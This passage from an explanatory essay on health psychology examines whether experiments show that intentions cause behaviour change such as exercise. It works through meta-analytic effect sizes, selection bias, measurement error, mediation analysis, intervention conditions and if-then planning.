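| McDermott and colleagues, all | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| McDermott and colleagues, eating | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
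| McDermott and colleagues, activity | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Only in Rhodes and Dickau's experiments did behavior change less than the full correlations predict, and the shortfall was small. The meta-analysis *Inconsistency between words and deeds* found a correlation of .41 for exercise alone, across 109 samples and 47,548 people, which predicts a change of 0.18. That is within the 95% confidence interval for the observed change, 0.06 to 0.23. So the effect on exercise is small, but there is very little evidence that it is smaller than the correlation implies.

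The near-perfect match for Webb and Sheeran doesn't prove that the whole correlation is causal, because an inflated correlation and some effects that bypass intention could produce the same match by coincidence. If common causes inflated the correlation, as they probably did, intentions should have changed behavior by less than 0.35, and something else must have caused the rest of the change. In the 15 comparison studies, for example, the rule predicts a change in behavior of at most 0.04, but the observed change was 0.20.

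Treatments aimed at attitudes exceeded the predicted effects by even more. Conner and Norman report an average correlation of .51 between attitudes and intentions across 521 tests. The treatments that changed attitudes by 0.47 should therefore have changed intentions by 0.24, but they changed intentions by 0.48.

The rule also applies a pattern found between people to changes within one person. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the cross-section* that the two can differ. People who intend to exercise may generally exercise more than people who don't, even if each person exercises out of habit in weeks when the intention is weak and stays home in weeks when it is strong. They cite a study in which about half of the variation in exercise intentions, and over three quarters of the variation in daily activity, was within the same people over time. A correlation between people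 could therefore overstate or understate how much someone's behavior changes when a leaflet changes their intention.

### Simulations of the same question

Psychologists have asked before how much behavior change to expect. *Simulating behaviour change interventions based on the theory of planned behaviour* (Fife-Schaw, Sheeran and Norman, 2007) used statistical simulations, and *How much behaviour change should we expect from health promotion campaigns* (Fife-Schaw and Abraham, 2009) proposed a way to assess a campaign before running it. In a simulation of this general kind, researchers take real questionnaire answers, raise some of the scores on a computer, and use the statistical relationship between answers and later behavior to predict what people would do.

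Sheeran and Webb cite the 2007 simulations, alongside the experiments, to stress the limits of changing intentions. But a simulation built on correlations treats them as causal. If it predicts a modest change in behavior, the correlations themselves imply a modest change, so an experiment that finds one has not shown them to be misleading.

### Why 28% and 3% of the variance are not comparable

Some of the confusion comes from the units. Researchers often report the correlation of .53 as 28% of the variance in behavior. With two groups of equal size, the experimental result, a d of 0.36, converts to an r of about .18, or 3% of the variance. Measured as variance, the effect of intentions seems about a ninth as large in experiments as in correlational studies.

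But the percentages measure different things. The 28% is the share of the variance in behavior that goes with differences in intention, while the 3% is the share that goes with being in the treated or untreated group. Most differences in intention have nothing to do with the treatment, since some people in both groups have wanted to exercise for years and others never will. A d of 0.66 corresponds to an r of .31, so the treatment accounts for about 10% of the variance in intention. If intention accounts for 28% of the variance in behavior, the treatment should account for 28% of 10%, or 2.8%. The observed 3% is close to this, just as the observed d of 0.36 was close to the predicted 0.35.

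### What happens when only successful treatments count

Webb and Sheeran included only experiments that significantly changed intentions, which also affects the comparison with behavior. In an invented example, five teams test the same leaflet, each with 50 people per group. The leaflet's true effect is 0.30 on intention and 0.15 on behavior, but the teams' results differ by chance. With groups of this size, a difference must reach about 0.40 to be significant.

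| Experiment | Measured change in intention (d) | Measured change in behavior (d) | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | No |
| B | 0.14 | 0.07 | No |
| C | 0.30 | 0.15 | No |
| D | 0.46 | 0.23 | Yes |
| E | 0.58 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Average of all five | 0.30 | 0.15 | |
| Average of D and E | 0.52 | 0.26 | |

A meta-analysis that includes only D and E puts the change in intention at 0.52, far above the true 0.30. The difference between the change in intention and the change in behavior also grows, from 0.15 to 0.26, so the leaflet appears to leave more intentions unfulfilled than it does.

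Behavior is still half of intention, though, because a treated group that happens to include more keen exercisers, like team E's, scores higher on both measures. Chance differences in intention carry over to behavior at roughly the rate given by the correlation, so the filter alone would not make behavior fall short of the prediction. But it would if the leaflet also affected behavior by a route other than intention. If that effect added 0.10 to every behavior figure, behavior would be 83% of intention across all five experiments but only 69% in D and E, because the filter inflates intention without changing the extra 0.10.

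The keen exercisers in team E's treated group would have exercised more even if intentions had no influence at all. So some of Webb and Sheeran's 0.36 may come from the filter selecting lucky experiments, and we can't tell how much from their averages. The filter has the opposite effect on the 15 comparison studies, which will include some experiments that were unlucky on both intention and behavior.

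Reviewers can add to the problem when an experiment tests several treatments. *Does changing attitudes, norms or self-efficacy change intentions and behaviour?* (2015), which reports a review with similar rules, describes choosing the treatment group that changed most on the targeted belief or attitude. If two treatments are equally effective and each group has 50 people, picking the better result adds about 0.08 to the measured change on average.

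### Measurement error and unpublished experiments

Questionnaires measure intentions imperfectly, which makes the predictions too low. In a survey on physical activity in the same project, the measures of attitudes, intentions and similar factors had reliabilities of .70 to .81. (Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise.) Noise spreads out the intention scores, which lowers d, and it also weakens the correlation with behavior. With a reliability of .75, correcting for both means dividing the prediction by .75. For Webb and Sheeran's experiments, this raises the prediction from 0.35 to 0.47 using the older correlation (r = .53), and from 0.28 to 0.37 using the newer one (r = .42). The observed 0.36 is then close to the prediction from the newer correlation and below the one from the older, so agreement to two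 decimal places deserves little weight.

Random noise in the behavior measure matters less, because it lowers the correlation and the observed change by the same proportion. Self-reports are a bigger worry. Intentions explain more of what people say they did than of what objective measures show, according to *Does Intention Strength Moderate the Intention–Health Behavior Relationship for Covid-19 Protection Behaviors?*. In *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour*, a systematic review, clinicians' intentions accounted for 15% to 40% of the variance in their self-reported behavior (correlations of about .39 to .63). When researchers observed the behavior or took it from records, the median correlation was .14. Most of those studies matched the intention question poorly to the behavior, and several were small, so .14 is probably too low. If the correlational studies relied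 on self-reports more than the experiments did, the predictions in the table are too high.

Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often, would have inflated the observed changes. If the true average change in behavior is well below 0.36, there may be a real shortfall after all. There is little evidence of such a bias here. In the review of attitudes, norms and self-efficacy, theses reported slightly *larger* effects on intention than journal articles did, though the difference was not quite significant. Effects on behavior did not differ significantly. McDermott and colleagues' 25 reports included only two dissertations.

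The predicted change in behavior for Webb and Sheeran's experiments ranges from about 0.15 to 0.47, depending on which correlation one uses and whether one corrects for noise. The observed change falls within that range, so it is not good evidence that intentions affected behavior less than the correlations suggested.

### The other intention-behavior gap

The phrase "intention-behavior gap" usually refers to something other than the difference between 0.66 and 0.36. Jekauc and colleagues describe two common meanings. Some researchers use it for the variance in behavior that intentions don't account for, which is more than 70% for physical activity. Others mean the share of people who intend to act and don't:

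gap = intenders who do not act ÷ all intenders

Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, combined 10 studies with 3,899 people to estimate that share. They found that 42% of people intended to be as active as health guidelines recommend and were, while 36% intended to be and weren't. Another 21% neither intended to be that active nor were, and 2% were that active without intending to be. The gap is 36 ÷ (36 + 42), or 46%, although the paper's summary also gives it as 48%. Feil and colleagues updated the analysis in 2023 with 29,600 people and found a gap of 47.6%.

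A 46% gap between intention and behavior could occur whether intentions have a large effect or none, because it measures only people who had an intention. In Rhodes and de Bruijn's data, 54% of intenders were active, compared with only 9% of non-intenders. If intentions caused that whole difference, giving someone an intention would make them six times as likely to be active, even though almost half of intenders fail to act. If 54% of non-intenders had been active too, the gap would still be 46%, but having an intention would make no difference.

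The 46% is also consistent with the correlational studies. The four percentages imply a correlation of about .38 between intending and acting, close to the .41 that other exercise studies found. Even with a correlation of that size, many people don't follow through on their intentions.

Sheeran and Webb nevertheless go straight from the modest experimental effect to naming these people, whom they call "inclined abstainers", as the main source of the discrepancy. It makes sense to help inclined abstainers, but a program can shrink the gap without changing anyone's behavior. If they all gave up their intentions, the gap would fall to zero and nobody would exercise more. Conversely, if a program gave 100 non-intenders an intention, and 54 of them became active instead of 9, the gap would stay at 46%.

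## Did the intention change behavior, or did the treatment work in other ways?

In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled, researchers randomly assigned who would receive a treatment, but they could not randomly assign who would have a strong intention. Random assignment therefore shows that the treatments changed both intentions and behavior, but not that behavior changed because intentions did.

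Someone who finishes a ten-week exercise course may well intend to exercise more. They may also know how to use a rowing machine, feel more confident, have a new friend who expects to see them on Tuesdays, and be in the habit of packing a gym bag. Any of these could take them to the gym in week eleven. Even a leaflet can do several things at once, since it might strengthen an intention, cause worry and mention the gym's opening hours. (A prompt that changes what an AI model says about its values may likewise tell the model how to act.)

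A health service that only wants to know whether the course works can ignore this question. But it matters to anyone who hopes to replace the course with a cheaper program that changes intentions just as much, because the cheaper program may leave out the part that changed behavior.

### The only-route condition

An experiment on a treatment is also an experiment on intentions if the treatment affects behavior only through the intention. Statisticians call this only-route condition the exclusion restriction.

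The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates how the condition can fail. An experimenter chooses which patients get a drug. The drug does nothing for their illness, but being treated helps them recover, so patients who take it recover more often than those who don't.

The philosopher James Woodward's definition of an intervention rules out such cases. Applied to intentions and exercise, it has four conditions:

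- The treatment alone determines the intention, so a person's friends, routine and tastes no longer influence it.
- The treatment does not affect exercise by a route that bypasses the intention.
- Nothing that affects exercise by another route also influences who gets the treatment.
- The treatment leaves all other causes of exercise unchanged, except those on the path that runs from the treatment through the intention to exercise.

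Random assignment ensures that who gets the treatment doesn't depend on people's health or free time. A treatment such as a leaflet can't completely determine people's intentions, because their friends and routines also influence them. But researchers can still use a treatment that only partly changes intentions to estimate their effect on behavior, as long as it doesn't affect behavior in any other way.

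The only-route condition allows other steps between the treatment and the behavior, as long as the treatment's effect passes through the intention. For example, a leaflet can improve someone's attitude towards running, which strengthens their intention to run, which leads them to buy running shoes and start running. But if the program hands out the shoes, some people may run because they have shoes, even if their intention didn't change, and the condition fails.

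### "Fat-handed" treatments

Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that treatments aimed at mental states rarely meet this condition. They call such treatments "fat-handed", because they change several things besides the one the researcher wanted to change. (Other philosophers, including Baumgartner and Gebharter, use the term for a different problem, in which changing a whole also changes the parts that make it up.)

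In a drug trial, a manufacturer can make two pills that differ only in the active ingredient. Psychologists cannot change a thought or a feeling as directly. They have to use instructions, messages or other stimuli, which seldom change only one mental state. Eronen and Bringmann give the example of making people feel a loss of control, which nobody can currently do without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety.

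Researchers also struggle to find out what else a treatment changed, because they can measure mental states only indirectly, for example through questionnaires. A manipulation check that confirms a change in intentions can't rule out other changes.

Eronen and Bringmann's main example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. In a typical experiment, people resist the temptation to eat cookies and then work on a difficult puzzle. If they do worse than others on the puzzle, they may have run short of self-control, but resisting the cookies may also have annoyed them or made them less willing to try. (A later replication in many laboratories found an average effect of only 0.04, so there may have been little to explain.)

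In some of the experiments on intentions, the treatment clearly changed more than its target. Sniehotta's message about other people's expectations also changed attitudes and perceived control, and the messages against binge drinking seem to have worked partly by changing students' confidence.

Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, adds that psychological treatments are usually "soft", meaning that they shift a mental state without overriding its usual causes. The imaginary treatment was not soft, because it gave all 100 people an intention to exercise regardless of their routines. After a real leaflet, people with an exercise routine still have stronger intentions than people without one.

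It isn't clear that psychologists should want a treatment that overrides the usual causes. Kaiserman (2018) reports in *Interventionism and mental surgery* that the philosopher John Campbell has claimed this account of causation needs amending for psychology, because it requires changes to mental states to be "surgical". People normally form an intention because they see reasons for it. A treatment that installed the intention regardless of their reasons would be closer to hypnosis than to persuasion, and we might learn little about ordinary intentions from its effects. Still, Campbell writes in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology* that much empirical research on psychological causes fits the general approach straightforwardly.

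Even if a treatment changed only intentions, its effect on behavior might depend on how it changed them. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses a similar problem with total cholesterol, which combines HDL, a type that protects against heart disease, with LDL, a type that promotes it. Two people can have the same total but different risks, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on risk. The same may be true of intention scores. One person scores 6 out of 7 because she enjoys swimming, and another because his doctor frightened him. If those two intentions affect behavior differently, experiments that use enjoyment and experiments that use fear will give different estimates of the effect of a one-point increase, and both estimates may be correct.

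### How much of the effect might have come by other routes?

If all of Webb and Sheeran's 47 tests met the only-route condition, dividing the change in behavior by the change in intention would give the effect of intentions:

0.36 ÷ 0.66 = 0.55

Raising intentions by one standard deviation would then change behavior by 0.55 of a standard deviation, which is a substantial effect.

But behavior also changed by 0.20 in the 15 comparison studies, where intentions changed by only 0.07. Suppose that the treatments in the 47 tests would have changed behavior about as much as those did if they too had barely changed intentions. The effect of intentions is then the extra change in behavior divided by the extra change in intention:

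(0.36 − 0.20) ÷ (0.66 − 0.07) = 0.16 ÷ 0.59 = 0.27

On this estimate, the change in intentions produced half of the 0.36 change in behavior (0.66 × 0.27 = 0.18), and the treatment produced the other half in other ways.

This is only an illustration, because it compares different studies. Nobody randomly assigned treatments to the group of 47 or the group of 15, and the two groups may differ in behaviors, people and kinds of treatment. The result is also sensitive to the average for the 15 studies, which is uncertain because there are so few of them. The table shows how the result changes if the true average is somewhat lower or higher than 0.20.

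| Change in behavior in the 15 studies (d) | Effect of one unit of intention | Share of the 0.36 that came through intentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 81% |
| 0.20 (observed) | 0.27 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 19% |

The estimate of one half could be too high or too low. If several of the 15 studies had people make if-then plans, which can change behavior without changing intentions, those treatments would have had unusually large effects that didn't come from changed intentions, and 0.27 would be too low. If instead the 47 tests used longer, more intensive programs, these may have taught more skills and built more confidence than the 15 treatments did, and 0.27 would be too high.

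Knittle and colleagues' analysis of exercise programs suggests a higher figure, about 0.55 per unit of intention, but it compared people with their own earlier answers rather than with an untreated group.

### Why mediation analysis does not settle it

Psychologists usually try to separate the routes by applying mediation analysis to a single experiment. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto call this the single-experiment design and describe it as the most common approach. In the invented exercise program from earlier, the analysis multiplied the one-point rise in intentions by 1.2, the number of extra monthly sessions associated with each extra point of intention *within* a group. The 1.2 is a correlation, and a common cause could produce all of it, because the experiment didn't randomly assign people's intentions within each group.

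Suppose that intentions have no effect on exercise. Half the people in each group have free evenings, which lead them both to intend to exercise and to do it. The program leads everyone who takes it to report stronger intentions, but they exercise more only because it also teaches them to use the equipment.

| Group | Intention score | Exercise sessions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, busy evenings | 3 | 6.8 |
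| Untreated, free evenings | 5 | 9.2 |
| Treated, busy evenings | 4 | 8.6 |
| Treated, free evenings | 6 | 11.0 |

The averages are the same as before, with intention at 4 without the program and 5 with it, and exercise at 8 sessions without it and 9.8 with it. Within each group, people with free evenings score 2 points higher on intention and exercise 2.4 sessions more, which is 1.2 sessions per point. The mediation analysis therefore attributes 1.2 of the 1.8 extra sessions to intentions, although the true figure is zero.

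What researchers want to know is how much less a treated person would exercise if the program had left their intention alone but had still given them everything else. In symbols,

effect through intention = Y(program, intention with program) − Y(program, intention without program)

where Y is the number of sessions. In this example, a treated person with busy evenings exercises 8.6 times a month with an intention of 4, and would still exercise 8.6 times with an intention of 3, so the effect is zero. But nobody can observe that second number, because the person either took the program, and has the intention that resulted, or didn't. Mediation analysis estimates it from other people in the same group who happen to have weaker intentions, and in this example those people also have busier evenings.

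Researchers can adjust for common causes they measured, such as free evenings, but not for ones they missed, such as a recent change of job.

Differences between people can mislead the analysis even without a common cause. For example, the program might raise intentions by 2 points in half the participants, who are too busy to act on them, and leave intentions unchanged in the other half, who would do 2.4 more sessions for each extra point. The average change in intention is 1 point and the average effect of a point is 1.2 sessions, so the product is again 1.2, even though nobody exercised more because of a changed intention. Eronen similarly warns that we can't infer what causes what in an individual from findings about groups.

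*Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), by Bullock, Green and Ha, discusses threats of this kind and concludes that identifying the mechanism behind an effect is much harder than psychologists had assumed, even with experiments.

Some errors understate the role of intentions. If the questionnaire measures intentions with a reliability of .75, random noise weakens the measured relationship between intention and exercise within each group. A measured effect of 1.2 sessions per point would then correspond to a true effect of 1.2 ÷ .75 = 1.6. A one-point rise in intention would explain 1.6 of the 1.8 extra sessions, leaving only 0.2 for other routes. Webb and Sheeran's finding that intentions only partly mediated the effect on behavior may therefore be partly due to imperfect questionnaires.

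Comparing correlational studies with experiments suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. In Conner and Norman's summary of correlational studies, attitudes have a partial correlation of .14 with behavior when past behavior is held constant. When intentions are held constant too, the correlation drops to .04, which is not distinguishable from zero, so intentions seem to account for nearly the whole link. But in experiments that changed attitudes, intentions accounted for only part of the effect on behavior. Conner and Norman suggest that a changed attitude can also affect behavior without any deliberate decision. Another possibility is that the treatments were fat-handed, meaning that they changed more than attitudes.

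### What the defenders of intentions can reply

Webb and Sheeran's best evidence that intention changed behavior is the correlation of .57 between changes in intention and changes in behavior, although stronger treatments may change everything more. We also can't tell from the correlation whether the effect of intentions is closer to 0.55 or 0.27. A correlation of .57 would mean an extra 0.57 in behavior for each extra unit of intention if effects on behavior varied as widely between experiments as effects on intention did, but an extra 0.29 if they varied half as widely.

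Measuring intentions before behavior also helps, but it doesn't rule out other earlier effects of the treatment. Someone who learned to row during the course, for example, had that skill before week eleven. If researchers first ask about intentions a month after a program begins, people may already have started exercising and may just be reporting that they plan to continue.

A more persuasive reply is that very different treatments have similar results. Webb and Sheeran's 47 tests included incentives, warnings about risk, social pressure and information. A skeptic could say that the incentives worked by rewarding exercise, the warnings by causing fear and the social pressure by making people feel watched, but this requires a separate explanation for each treatment. It is simpler to say that they all worked by changing intentions. Eronen and Bringmann themselves put more trust in findings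 that researchers can detect in several independent ways, as Darwin did when he found similar patterns in pigeons, cattle and dogs.

However, such agreement makes it more certain that treatments that change intentions tend to change behavior. It doesn't rule out a side effect that all the treatments share. For example, they all draw attention to the behavior, and many probably make people more confident. Answering questions about their intentions may also affect people's behavior, but a comparison group that answers the same questions would be affected too.

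The data do count against one shared side effect, which is that treated people report what they think the researchers want to hear. That would raise scores for both intention and behavior on questionnaires, but it couldn't add visits to a gym's attendance records. Conner and Norman report that Webb and Sheeran typically found *larger* effects with objective measures of behavior than with self-reports. In the later meta-analysis of treatments that changed attitudes, better randomization and blinding also went with larger effects on behavior. (Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.)

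These replies make it hard to believe that intentions had no effect on behavior in these experiments, but they still allow wide disagreement about how large the effect was.

### Comparing treatments with different side effects

A better test would use several treatments that have as little in common as possible apart from their effect on intentions. If the intention is the only route to behavior, and a point of intention does the same thing however it came about, dividing the change in behavior by the change in intention should give about the same answer each time. In an invented example:

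| Treatment | Change in intention (d) | Change in behavior (d) | Behavior ÷ intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk by a doctor | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Videos of people enjoying exercise | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Ten-week course | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The talk and the videos both suggest that behavior changes by 0.50 for each unit of change in intention. At that rate, the course's effect on intentions should have changed behavior by 0.25, so the remaining 0.20 probably came from something else, such as practice on the equipment. The agreement between the talk and the videos is useful only if they don't share a side effect. If both also made people more confident, in proportion to their effect on intentions, both would give the same wrong estimate.

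Such a test also needs many participants. With 100 people in each group, chance can easily raise or lower each of these effects by more than 0.2, enough to hide the difference between the course and the talk.

*Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) describes a more systematic version, in which researchers change each variable in turn and record what else changes. If attitudes affect intentions and intentions affect exercise, changing attitudes should change both intentions and exercise, changing intentions should change only exercise, and changing exercise should change neither attitudes nor intentions. A step called transitive reduction then removes the direct link from attitudes to exercise, because the route through intentions is enough to explain the pattern.

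Removing the direct effect of attitudes on exercise reflects a preference for the simpler explanation, though. If attitudes affected exercise directly as well as through intentions, the same variables would change in each experiment. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to look at how much exercise changes, or prevent intentions from changing.

### Holding the intention still

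Factorial experiments, like those by Norman and colleagues and by Sniehotta, can measure the effect of each part of a program separately. Suppose an exercise course consists of persuasion and practice with the equipment. Researchers could give some people both, some only the persuasion, some only the practice, and some neither. If these groups exercise 9.8, 8.6, 9.2 and 8 times a month, persuasion adds 0.6 sessions and practice adds 1.2. If most of the change in intention comes from the persuasion, that change can't account for most of the extra exercise.

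Factorial designs separate the parts of a treatment, but not the mental states that each part affects. The persuasion in this example might still work by making people confident.

Researchers can test whether a program works without changing intentions by trying to keep intentions the same in both groups. They might persuade everyone to commit to three exercise sessions a week, then teach a randomly chosen half to use the equipment. If intentions stay equal but the half who had lessons exercise more, the lessons worked without changing intentions. Geneticists do something similar when they suspect that a backup gene takes over if the main one fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can switch off the backup gene first and then vary the main one to see what it does.

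Researchers could also try to block the change in intention. One group would take the exercise course as usual, and another would take the same course plus material about the drawbacks of exercise, chosen to keep their intentions where they started. If exercise increases equally in both groups, the change in intention probably wasn't needed. If it increases only in the first group, the change probably was needed, unless the added material discouraged people in some other way.

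Blocking is limited because researchers need a second treatment to hold an intention constant, and that treatment can be fat-handed too. They can reduce the problem by choosing comparison treatments that resemble the real one in every other respect. For example, Conner and Norman describe a 2016 experiment by Carfora and colleagues on eating fruit and vegetables. Some participants received messages about how eating them feels, some received messages about their benefits, and some received none. Comparing the two message groups is more informative than comparing either with the group that received none, because both read something that encouraged them to eat fruit and vegetables.

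### The experimental medicine approach

Conner and Norman organize their review around a research program that breaks the problem into four stages, known as the experimental medicine approach:

1. **Identification.** Researchers choose something that might cause the behavior and that they might be able to change, such as an intention.
2. **Validation.** They test whether it is related to behavior, and whether behavior changes when it changes.
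3. **Engagement.** They look for techniques that change it, and measure how large the change is.
4. **Intervention.** They test whether a treatment that uses those techniques changes behavior, and whether it does so by changing the intended target.

The main advantage of measuring intentions as well as behavior is that researchers can learn more from a failure. If a program doesn't increase exercise, they can check whether it changed people's intentions. If it didn't, they need a better technique for changing them. If it did, they may need to target something other than intentions.

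The approach still needs the only-route condition, though. Validation relies largely on experiments like those in Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis, where treatments may have affected behavior in several ways, and the final stage usually relies on mediation analysis. For example, in Carfora and colleagues' experiment, messages about how eating fruit and vegetables feels appeared to improve people's feelings about it, which strengthened their intentions and led them to eat more. But the researchers randomly assigned only the messages, so the links from feelings to intentions and from intentions to eating are still correlations.

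## When does a changed intention lead to action?

The average change in behavior in Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis was 0.36, but behavior changed a good deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others. To find out why, Webb and Sheeran looked for moderators, which are conditions that make an effect larger or smaller. According to Conner and Norman, it made no difference whether the participants were students. But behavior changed more when people had control over it, when it was good for their health, when it was unlikely to be a habit, and when researchers measured it within about 11 weeks.

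### Conditions that mattered in the experiments

The result for control is the easiest to explain. Someone who intends to swim twice a week also needs a pool, free evenings and the ability to swim, and a leaflet that strengthens the intention doesn't provide any of these.

Correlational studies give this explanation only mixed support. *Perceived behavioral control moderating effects in the theory of planned behavior*, a meta-analysis of 39 studies with 13,121 people, found that the link between intention and behavior did depend on how much control people felt they had. But Sheeran and Webb describe the findings on perceived control as inconsistent, perhaps because people overestimate how difficult behaviors are. (Conner and Norman report this explanation the other way round, as underestimating. Either mistake would make a person's sense of control a poor guide to their actual control.)

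Treatments that encouraged healthy behaviors such as exercise also had larger effects than those aimed at risky ones such as smoking. Conner and Norman link this to the prototype-willingness model, according to which people often take unplanned risks in response to their company and circumstances. For example, a student may intend to have two drinks but have six because nobody else is going home.

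Another possibility is that it's harder to give something up than to take something up. In the 2016 meta-analysis of treatments that changed attitudes, treatments meant to increase a behavior had larger effects than those meant to reduce one. Since people mostly need to take up healthy behaviors and give up risky ones, the two explanations are difficult to separate.

Behaviors changed less when people performed them often and in a stable setting, as with putting on a seat belt. According to *Interventions to Break and Create Consumer Habits* (Verplanken and Wood, 2006), with enough repetition the setting comes to trigger the action without input from the person's intentions.

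The later evidence on this point is mixed. The 2016 meta-analysis found smaller effects on frequent preventive behaviors, such as diet, than on infrequent ones, such as cancer screening. But *Does changing attitudes, norms or self-efficacy change intentions and behaviour?* found no significant difference between behaviors likely to be habits and other behaviors. In McDermott and colleagues' data, treatments changed eating about twice as much as physical activity, even though people eat several times a day, often in the same places.

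Finally, effects were larger in experiments that followed people for no longer than the median of 11.5 weeks. In the longer ones, the change in intention may have worn off. Suppose a treatment changes intentions by 0.66 at first, but the change has shrunk to 0.30 by the time people have a chance to act. The rule from earlier, which multiplies the change in intention by the correlation of .53, then predicts a change in behavior of 0.16 instead of 0.35. The weaker result would be evidence that the treatment's effect on intentions faded, not that intentions have little effect on behavior while they last.

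These comparisons between experiments are correlational. An experiment on smoking probably differs from one on taking vitamins in how much control people have over the behavior, whether they do it in company, and how habitual it is. The comparisons are also imprecise, because splitting 47 tests at the median leaves only about 23 in each group.

### Intentions that last

Researchers have studied many more moderators in correlational studies. The best supported is stability, or how little a person's intention changes over time. Researchers measure it by asking the same people about their intentions twice and comparing the answers.

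Conner and Norman describe a 2007 study by Conner and Godin in which the correlation between intention and behavior was .60 for people with stable intentions and .27 for people with unstable ones. If half of each group intended to act and half of each group acted, a correlation of .60 would mean that 80% of those who intended to act did so, compared with 20% of those who didn't intend to. With a correlation of .27, the figures would be about 64% and 36%.

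If these correlations were entirely causal, a treatment that changed intentions by 0.66 would change behavior by 0.40 in people with stable intentions and by 0.18 in people with unstable ones. The average effect of 0.36 could therefore combine a large effect on some people with a small effect on others.

Other research, cited by the National Cancer Institute, found that intentions to attend health screening or eat a low-fat diet predicted behavior better if they stayed fairly stable over a year. In studies of physical activity, stability made a significant difference in 10 of 13 tests.

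Stability may also explain why people act on their intentions more often when they feel certain about them or expect to regret not acting. In a 2003 study by Sheeran and Abraham, these differences disappeared once the researchers took stability into account. Perhaps certainty and expected regret matter mainly because they stop people from changing their minds.

But we can't infer that making people's intentions more stable would lead them to exercise more. A routine, such as exercising with a friend, could produce both the stable intention and the exercise. Two months of regular exercise may also help sustain the intention. And some people with unstable intentions will have dropped them before they had a chance to act. Their earlier answers predict their behavior poorly because those answers are out of date, even if people act on whatever intention they have at the time.

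### Conflict, priority and difficulty

Rhodes, Cox and Seyar (2022), in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, reviewed 129 studies of when people act on their intentions to be physically active. Most of the evidence was again correlational. People acted on their intentions more when exercise conflicted less with their other goals, an association that was significant in 6 of 9 tests. They also did so more when they were committed to the intention, enjoyed exercise or thought of themselves as exercisers.

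More surprisingly, the review found no evidence that physical capability, social opportunity or environmental opportunity affected whether people acted on their intentions. This counts against the idea that obstacles such as bad knees or a distant gym stop people from doing what they intend. But people may take such obstacles into account before they form an intention. Someone with bad knees may never intend to run, in which case the bad knees would reduce both intention and behavior without weakening the link between them.

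Difficulty does seem to matter for other behaviors. Intentions predict behavior less well when the goal is hard to achieve and among people in more deprived circumstances. Conner and Norman suggest that the same goal may be harder for people with less time and fewer resources.

In a study of eight ways to protect against Covid-19, such as wearing a face mask, stronger intentions better predicted changes in behavior. That advantage disappeared once the researchers took account of how stable the intentions were, how much they conflicted with other intentions and how much priority people gave them. Priority means giving one goal more importance and resources than others for a while.

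Few experiments have tried to change any of these moderators. Conner and Norman cite some that support raising the priority of a goal, and two studies, of cervical screening and of visits to a sports center, in which just asking people about the regret they would feel if they didn't act changed how closely their behavior followed their intentions. They want many more such experiments, because without them researchers can't rule out that a stable or high-priority intention is just a sign that someone was going to act anyway.

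### Adding a plan to an intention

People who don't act on an intention often give a reason other than having changed their minds. Prestwich and colleagues cite a study of women who had intended to examine their breasts for signs of cancer but hadn't done so. Of these women, 70% said they forgot. In another study, 45% of people who didn't carry out an intention to exercise said they were too busy. These reasons may be excuses, but people do forget easily. Sheeran and Webb describe a laboratory experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do something they had intended to do five seconds earlier. When their attention was divided, 24% forgot.

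An implementation intention, or if-then plan, is meant to help with such problems. Someone who already intends to exercise might plan, "If I have finished my coffee tomorrow morning, I will jog for 20 minutes before work."

In an experiment on implementation intentions, everyone may start with the same intention, and researchers randomly choose who also makes a plan. The treatment is therefore not meant to change how strongly people intend to act. (The philosopher Alfred Mele has used these experiments to argue that conscious intentions can make a difference.)

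According to Prestwich and colleagues, a plan could work by making the person more likely to notice the chosen opportunity and by linking that opportunity to the action, so that the person starts with little further thought. Without a plan, the would-be jogger finishes the coffee and still has to decide what exercise to do and whether to do it now or wait until evening.

In a 1999 experiment by Aarts and colleagues, half the participants planned how to collect a coupon from a nearby room, and the other half planned how to spend it. In an apparently unrelated task that followed, the first group recognized words such as "corridor" faster. Later, 80% of the first group collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the second group.

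Both groups made a plan about the coupon, so planning in general can't explain the difference, although thinking about the route may also have reminded people to go. In a 2008 version by Webb and Sheeran, the comparison group intended to collect the coupon but made no plan. 64% of the planners collected it, compared with 39% of the comparison group.

Forming a plan hardly changes the intention itself. Across 13 studies, it changed the strength of intentions by an average of only 0.10. If intentions and behavior correlate at .53, this would change behavior by about 0.05, far less than the reported effects of plans on behavior.

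### How well plans work

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) found that implementation intentions had an average effect of 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals, across 94 tests. According to Prestwich and colleagues, the tests had 8,461 participants, and the effect was about the same for self-reports (0.63) as for objective measures (0.67). Almost half of the studies were unpublished, and these found effects as large as the published ones.

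Later estimates are lower. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), a meta-analysis of 642 tests, found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether researchers had measured thoughts, feelings or behavior. A glossary entry on the website The Behavioral Scientist gives the average as 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behavior. One correction for publication bias reduced the overall average to 0.15.

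| What the plans were for | Tests | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of goals, 2006 | 94 | 0.65 |
| Eating healthy food | 15 | 0.51 |
| Eating less unhealthy food | 9 | 0.29 |
| Physical activity, soon after planning and later | 21 | 0.30 |
| Physical activity, at a later follow-up | 19 | 0.24 |
| All outcomes, 2024 | 642 | 0.36 |

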